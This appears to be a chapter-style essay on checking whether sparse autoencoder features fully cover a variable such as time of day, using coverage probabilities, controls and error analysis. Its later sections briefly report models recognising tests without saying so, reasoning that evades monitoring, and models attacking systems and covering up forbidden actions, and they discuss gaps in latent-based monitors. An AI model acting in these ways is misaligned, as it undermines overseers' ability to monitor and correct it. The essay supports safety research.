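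## Running the check on a language model

Mathematics determines which neurons a network needs for addition modulo 23. Nobody has a comparable theory for most of what a language model represents, so an auditor has to choose a variable, decide what a complete family would look like, and work out how likely a gap is to appear by chance. The procedure proposed here combines steps from the earlier cases and is not an established protocol.

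### From a variable to a coverage plot

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a dictionary has latents for every time of day. Time of day is circular, like orientation, and ordinary text often mentions it. Before recording any activations, the auditor writes down how many latents to expect, how wide their tuning curves should be and how they should be spaced. Otherwise the auditor could too easily find a theory afterwards to explain any gaps.

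The expected spacing may be uneven, since efficient coding predicts more latents for the times that text mentions most. The auditor can allow for this by stretching the axis so that the expected spacing becomes even. If noon should have twice as many latents per hour as 4 a.m., the hour around noon gets twice as much of the circle as the hour around 4 a.m.

The next step is to vary the time of day in the input. Using times ten minutes apart gives 144 test values, and 200 sentences for each value give 28,800 inputs. The sentences should express the time in several ways, such as "4:10 a.m." and "ten past four in the morning", but their other content should be the same at every hour. If only the morning sentences mention breakfast, a latent for breakfast will look like a latent for the morning.

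The auditor then records the average response of every neuron and latent at every time, in more than one layer. Some units will have several peaks. For example, a latent for the number nine would respond at both 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., much as Llama's digit latents responded every ten years. Position on a 12-hour clock may therefore need its own plot.

Deciding which units belong to the family is error-prone. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, a test that one unrelated latent in 1,000 passes by chance will let in about 66 false members. If the real family has ten members, the false ones will hide its gaps, because 66 tuning curves placed at random, each covering a fifth of the day, leave on average less than a millionth of the day uncovered. A simple precaution is to select latents using half of the sentences and repeat the test on the other half. If chance passes in the two halves are independent,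 the expected number of false members falls to about 0.07.

Neuroscientists have a well-known example of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test findings against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain the results are.

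For a coverage audit, this suggests two controls. One is to shuffle the times among the sentences and repeat the selection. Any latents that still seem tuned to time were selected by chance. The other is to repeat the audit on a copy of the model with random weights, using an SAE trained on that copy. If the same neat family of latents appears, it comes from the wording of the sentences or from the SAE, not from anything the model learned.

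With the family chosen, the auditor can compute coverage at each time s as

C(s) = Σ rᵢ(s)/mᵢ

where rᵢ(s) is the average response of unit i and mᵢ is its maximum. Dividing by the maximum stops one strong unit from hiding the absence of several weaker ones. It also removes real differences in gain, so an auditor who expects those should plot the raw sum too.

### How many gaps chance produces

Now suppose the family has no regular spacing at all. It has N tuning curves, each covering a fraction a of the circle, and their positions are random and independent. One curve misses a given point with probability 1 − a, so all of them miss it with probability

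(1 − a)^N

This is also the expected fraction of the circle left uncovered. *Trade-offs between spatial and temporal resolutions in stochastic super-resolution microscopy techniques* (2016) uses the same formula to calculate how quickly random patches of an image cover a circular structure.

A gap begins wherever one curve ends and no other curve covers that point. There are N such ends, and the other N − 1 curves all miss any one of them with probability (1 − a)^(N−1), so the expected number of gaps is

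N(1 − a)^(N−1)

The probability of no gaps is harder to calculate, but Stevens found it in 1939. Arnold (2007), in *Majorization*, gives the formula as

P(full coverage) = Σ (−1)^k C(N, k) (1 − ka)^(N−1)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k curves out of N. The sum starts at k = 0 and leaves out any term in which ka is greater than 1.

When ten curves that each cover a fifth of the circle are placed at random, the average uncovered fraction is 11%, the expected number of gaps is 1.3, and the probability of full coverage is only 8%. About 53% of these families have one gap, 36% have two and 3% have three. The average gap is 29° wide, or nearly two hours on a 24-hour dial. One family in 20 has a gap of at least 88°, or almost six hours. Five evenly spaced curves would cover the circle, but it takes 30 random ones to cover it with a probability of 95%.

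A gap is therefore informative only if the family is known to be more evenly spaced than chance. In an even ring of ten units, neighbours are 36° apart, and losing one leaves a gap of 72°. But when ten units are placed at random, 92% of such families have a gap at least that large with nothing missing.

The other members can show whether the family is regular. For ten random positions, the probability that every pair of neighbours is at least a fraction x of the circle apart is

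(1 − 10x)^9

If ten latents were placed independently and uniformly at random around a circle, the chance that they would all be at least 10° apart is about 1 in 19. The chance falls to about 1 in 1,500 for a minimum spacing of 20° and 1 in 10 million for 30°. The retina's exclusion zones provide the same kind of evidence in two dimensions. Ten latents with nine gaps of about 33° and one of about 65° would look very much like a ring of eleven with one missing.

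As with the curve detectors, overlap between neighbours may turn such a gap into a dip, so the auditor should look for dips as well as empty stretches.

Real tuning curves also vary in width. Huffer and Shepp (1986), in *On the Probability of Covering the Circle by Random Arcs*, thought a simple formula for unequal widths probably could not be found. They later proved, as Arnold recounts, that making the widths more unequal while keeping the same total never makes full coverage less likely. In the extreme case, one curve is wide enough to cover everything. The 8% figure is therefore the lowest chance of full coverage for that total width, and using it can make a gap seem less surprising than it is. The practical solution is to simulate curves with the measured widths, place them at random thousands of times, and count how often a gap as large as the observed one appears.

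The test values also need to be close together. Boucher (2011) warns in *Circle Covering by Arcs* that some gaps between random arcs are too small to see. In the example with ten curves, 38% of chance gaps are narrower than an hour, so hourly tests could miss them. Testing every ten minutes could miss fewer than 8%.

### Adding more variables

The number of units needed grows quickly when each one responds to a particular combination of variables. If a unit covers a fifth of the range of each variable, it covers a twenty-fifth of all the combinations of two variables and a 625th of the combinations of four:

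| Variables | Units needed in an even grid | Random units needed to leave 1% uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 2 | 25 | 113 |
| 3 | 125 | 574 |
| 4 | 625 | 2,876 |

The number of tests also multiplies with each added variable. Four variables with 20 values each have 160,000 combinations, so the auditor would need 160,000 sentences to test each combination just once.

Plotting one variable at a time takes less work but can hide a missing unit. In the even grid for two variables, five units share each fifth of the first variable's range, so losing one lowers coverage there by 20%. With three variables the drop is 4%, and with four it is 0.8%, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

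The totals are much smaller if the network represents each variable separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares. With four variables of ten values each, the first arrangement needs 40 latents and the second needs 10,000. An auditor who expects one arrangement and finds the other will badly misjudge how many latents are missing, even though both can describe every combination.

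### Tuning that depends on the test

Simple test inputs can mislead us about how units respond to natural ones. Researchers measured the colour tuning of cells in area V4 of two macaques, using single-hue screens and photographs of everyday scenes. Hue strongly affected the cells' firing in both cases, but a cell's tuning to the screens did not predict its tuning in photographs. This is probably because the cells respond to combinations of hue and other properties.

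A language model's latents may behave in the same way. They could tile the times of day evenly in short sentences about trains leaving at different times, but not in novels or emails. The auditor should therefore compute coverage separately for each kind of text before combining them. A gap that appears only in the train sentences is weak evidence about the model in general. If a latent prefers 3 a.m. in one kind of text and 3 p.m. in another, the combined plot will show two peaks, even though the latent has only one in each kind of text.

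Fitting a smooth curve to the measurements can cause further errors. In *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation*, Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016) fitted eight kinds of curve to recordings from motion-sensitive cells in macaques. All eight fitted nearly every cell well. A Gaussian, the usual choice, was the best for only 6% to 15% of cells, depending on the experiment. When the researchers made artificial data from a known curve and added realistic noise, they again couldn't tell from the quality of the fit which curve was right.

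A cell's estimated preferred value can depend on the fitted curve, so choosing a different curve may move or close a gap between preferred values. Helmer and colleagues recommend taking features such as the preferred direction directly from the measured responses. The auditor can also calculate coverage without a fitted curve, by adding up the averages.

But those averages must be accurate. In one of Helmer's experiments, a typical cell's response to the same stimulus varied from trial to trial by 72% of its mean. If a latent's response to "4:10 a.m." varied that much between sentences, an average over ten sentences would have a typical error of 23%, and an auditor could easily mistake noise for a dip. Averaging over 200 sentences would reduce the error to 5%.

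Responses below the resting level can also create false gaps. Many cells in areas V1 and V4 of the macaque fire steadily in front of a blank grey screen. One kind of image makes such a cell fire more, and a different kind makes it fire less. A plot that counts only increases would miss the second kind. Standard SAE latents can't go below zero, but the neurons in many language models can. For these neurons, the auditor should plot increases and decreases from the average separately, because in a combined sum one unit's increase could cancel another's decrease and create a gap where both are responding.

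### Looking inside a gap

If a gap remains after these tests, the auditor can start searching it. If no known latent responds between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m., for example, the auditor can first train a probe to predict the time from the model's activations, using some wordings for training and others for testing. If the probe distinguishes 3 a.m. from 4 a.m., the activations contain the information, and the dictionary has probably missed it, spread it over several latents or absorbed it into another latent. If the probe fails in every layer and the model can't answer questions about those hours, the search may not have missed anything.

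A larger dictionary might contain the missing latents, but it will also divide some known latents more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* distinguishes these two kinds of latent with SAE stitching, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. An added latent that makes the reconstructed activations more accurate carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that makes them less accurate duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented.

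Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers used the latents' directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2, a latent from the larger SAE usually helped if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, they lowered the limit to 0.4. The GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, and the larger ones contained information missing from the smaller ones, as well as finer divisions of what the smaller ones already captured.

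To apply this to the gap, the auditor would add the larger SAE's new latents and measure the improvement at each hour. An improvement only between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. would be good evidence that the latents belong in the gap, while an equal improvement at every hour would suggest that they represent something else.

The last step is to test whether the model uses the information. The auditor could take a sentence set at noon, replace the part of the activation that represents noon with the part that represents 3 a.m., as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts, and check whether the model continues the story as if it were the middle of the night. All of these tests need a comparison with a well-covered stretch of the same length. A probe that separates 3 a.m. from 4 a.m. is less impressive if it also separates times that the model treats identically.

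### Deception has no dial

Time of day is an easy case because everyone agrees on the values. It is much less clear what an auditor should vary to check a family of deception latents. The auditor could vary how false a statement is, how likely it is to mislead the listener, or how much harm it could do. Each choice gives a different plot, and no theory predicts how many units to expect on any of them. The model might also represent deception along a single direction, which wouldn't form a tiling.

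Some components of deception are easier to measure. An auditor could vary how likely a statement is to be true, or how much the listener already knows, and look for gaps in the features that cover each range. But complete families of features for both would not rule out a separate feature for deception, just as complete tilings of the known retinal cell types did not rule out BC1B.

This is a serious limitation for safety. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original reason for reverse-engineering language models was to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen. People were still discovering unexpected abilities in large models years after training. A check that starts from a known variable can't anticipate such problems on its own. Cammarata similarly complains that research that begins with a list of hypothetical features and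 tries to extract them all usually ignores the original network.

Some methods can suggest variables that nobody has listed. One is to group latents that tend to be active together. Another is to use a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It has two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible.

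Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. An auditor could write prompts that range from ordinary conversations to obvious tests and look for latents that respond to different parts of that range. The descriptions aren't reliable enough to use alone, because training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods.

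### Measures that need no list

Other measures of completeness don't require the auditor to choose a variable. The most common is the share of variance that an SAE explains. A low share shows that the SAE is missing something, but a high share is only weak evidence that it has captured rare features. Suppose a feature appears in one token out of a million and accounts for a tenth of the activation's variance when it does. Over all tokens, it accounts for about one ten-millionth of the variance, so an SAE that misses it can still score 99.9999%. A coverage test would give this feature as much weight as any other, because the auditor chooses how often each value appears.

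Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part that SAEs fail to explain. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation x, using a matrix B:

x − SAE(x) = Bx + nonlinear error

Bx typically accounted for about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72%, so the error was not purely random noise. The size of the error was even more predictable.

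Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with the same number of active latents. As the dictionary grew, the linear part of the error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same. This suggests that most of the features a larger dictionary could still learn are in the linear part. If so, the shortfall in explained variance exaggerates the number of missing features, because some of it would remain even after an SAE had learned every feature.

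To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. Restoring either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Choosing the active latents with a more powerful procedure reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

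Larger SAEs also made their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor can therefore use a small SAE to find passages that a larger one will probably reconstruct poorly, then look for what those passages have in common, which could reveal a variable to plot.

The error can also help when the variable is known. If it rises between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m., where coverage is low, the SAE is probably missing information about those hours. If it doesn't rise, other latents are probably supplying the information, as in feature absorption. Variance explained would not show this second kind of gap.

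New latents in a larger dictionary provide more specific evidence than an error does, because a researcher can examine what each one responds to. They may reveal features nobody thought to look for. But comparing dictionaries won't expose a feature that all of them fail to learn, whereas a prediction from theory still could.

Counting new latents is also not the same as counting features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* trained further SAEs on the directions of existing latents and found that many could be broken down. A latent for Einstein, for example, separated into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Adding an Einstein latent to a dictionary that already has all the parts does not make the dictionary more complete.

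### Counting what a search never found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live on an island. Arnold describes the simplest version, in which a researcher catches n butterflies, finds r species among them, and assumes that all species are equally easy to catch. If the true number of species is no greater than n, the best unbiased estimate is

S(n + 1, r)/S(n, r)

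where S(n, r) is the number of ways to divide n objects into r groups. Five butterflies from three species give 90/25, or 3.6 species.

A version with two searches suits SAEs better. Suppose two independently trained dictionaries contain n₁ and n₂ features, with m in common. The second dictionary found a share m/n₁ of the first one's features. If it found the same share of all features, the total is

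n₁n₂/m

If one dictionary has 80 features, the other has 70, and they share 56, the estimated total is 100 features. The two dictionaries together contain 94, so about six are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that all features are equally easy to find, which is badly wrong for SAEs because they tend to miss rare concepts. Suppose each SAE has a 90% chance of finding each of 100 common features and a 1% chance of finding each of 900 rare ones. Each SAE finds 99 features on average, and two SAEs have about 81 in common, so the estimate is about 121 when the true number is 1,000. Arnold notes that estimates for butterflies are also too low when they assume all species are equally easy to catch, and that the bias grows with the differences between species.

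Such an estimate is best read as a rough minimum, and only if latents that divide one feature between them are grouped. Without grouping, two SAEs that split the same feature differently will seem to have found different features, and the estimate will be too high.

Each method can reveal some omissions that the others miss:

| Method | What it can detect that coverage can't | What coverage can detect that it can't |
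|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Large omissions involving unknown variables | Missing latents for rare values |
| Linear part of the SAE's error | Signs that a larger dictionary could learn more | A hole that another latent has filled |
| New latents in a larger dictionary | Particular features that nobody predicted | A gap that every dictionary shares |
| Unseen-species estimate | A rough minimum for the number of missing features | Which values the missing units should respond to |

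### Is a full explanation a realistic goal?

Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer have a complete account of a network as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with experiments to measure progress. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to break models down into understandable components, described a similar shift on December 3, 2026.

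Lindsey says Anthropic made its decision partly because other work was more urgent. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its output and written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. These reasons for putting other work first would apply even if a full explanation were possible.

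The evidence on SAEs gives more direct reason for doubt. The nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow, which suggests that increasing their size won't be enough to produce a complete list of features. The Einstein example also raises the question of whether a single correct list exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* leaves that question open and recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

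Cammarata is more optimistic because he thinks the early difficulty had mostly fixable causes, namely flaws in InceptionV1's architecture, made worse by weak tools. He thinks researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first separating them into hidden features. If he is right, listing a model's neurons is straightforward, and explaining how they combine is harder. testingthewaters finds Goodfire's evidence interesting but points out that outsiders can't tell how well the methods work on commercial models with secret designs, though some of the work probably carries over.

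A coverage check can be useful without settling this debate, because it can be run on one variable at a time. Suppose a company uses a few latents to monitor whether a model represents its situation as a test. If the latents respond to obvious tests and to ordinary conversations but not to anything in between, the monitor will miss the ambiguous cases. An auditor could find that gap by writing prompts that range gradually from ordinary conversation to obvious test and plotting the latents' responses, even if most of the model remained unexplained.
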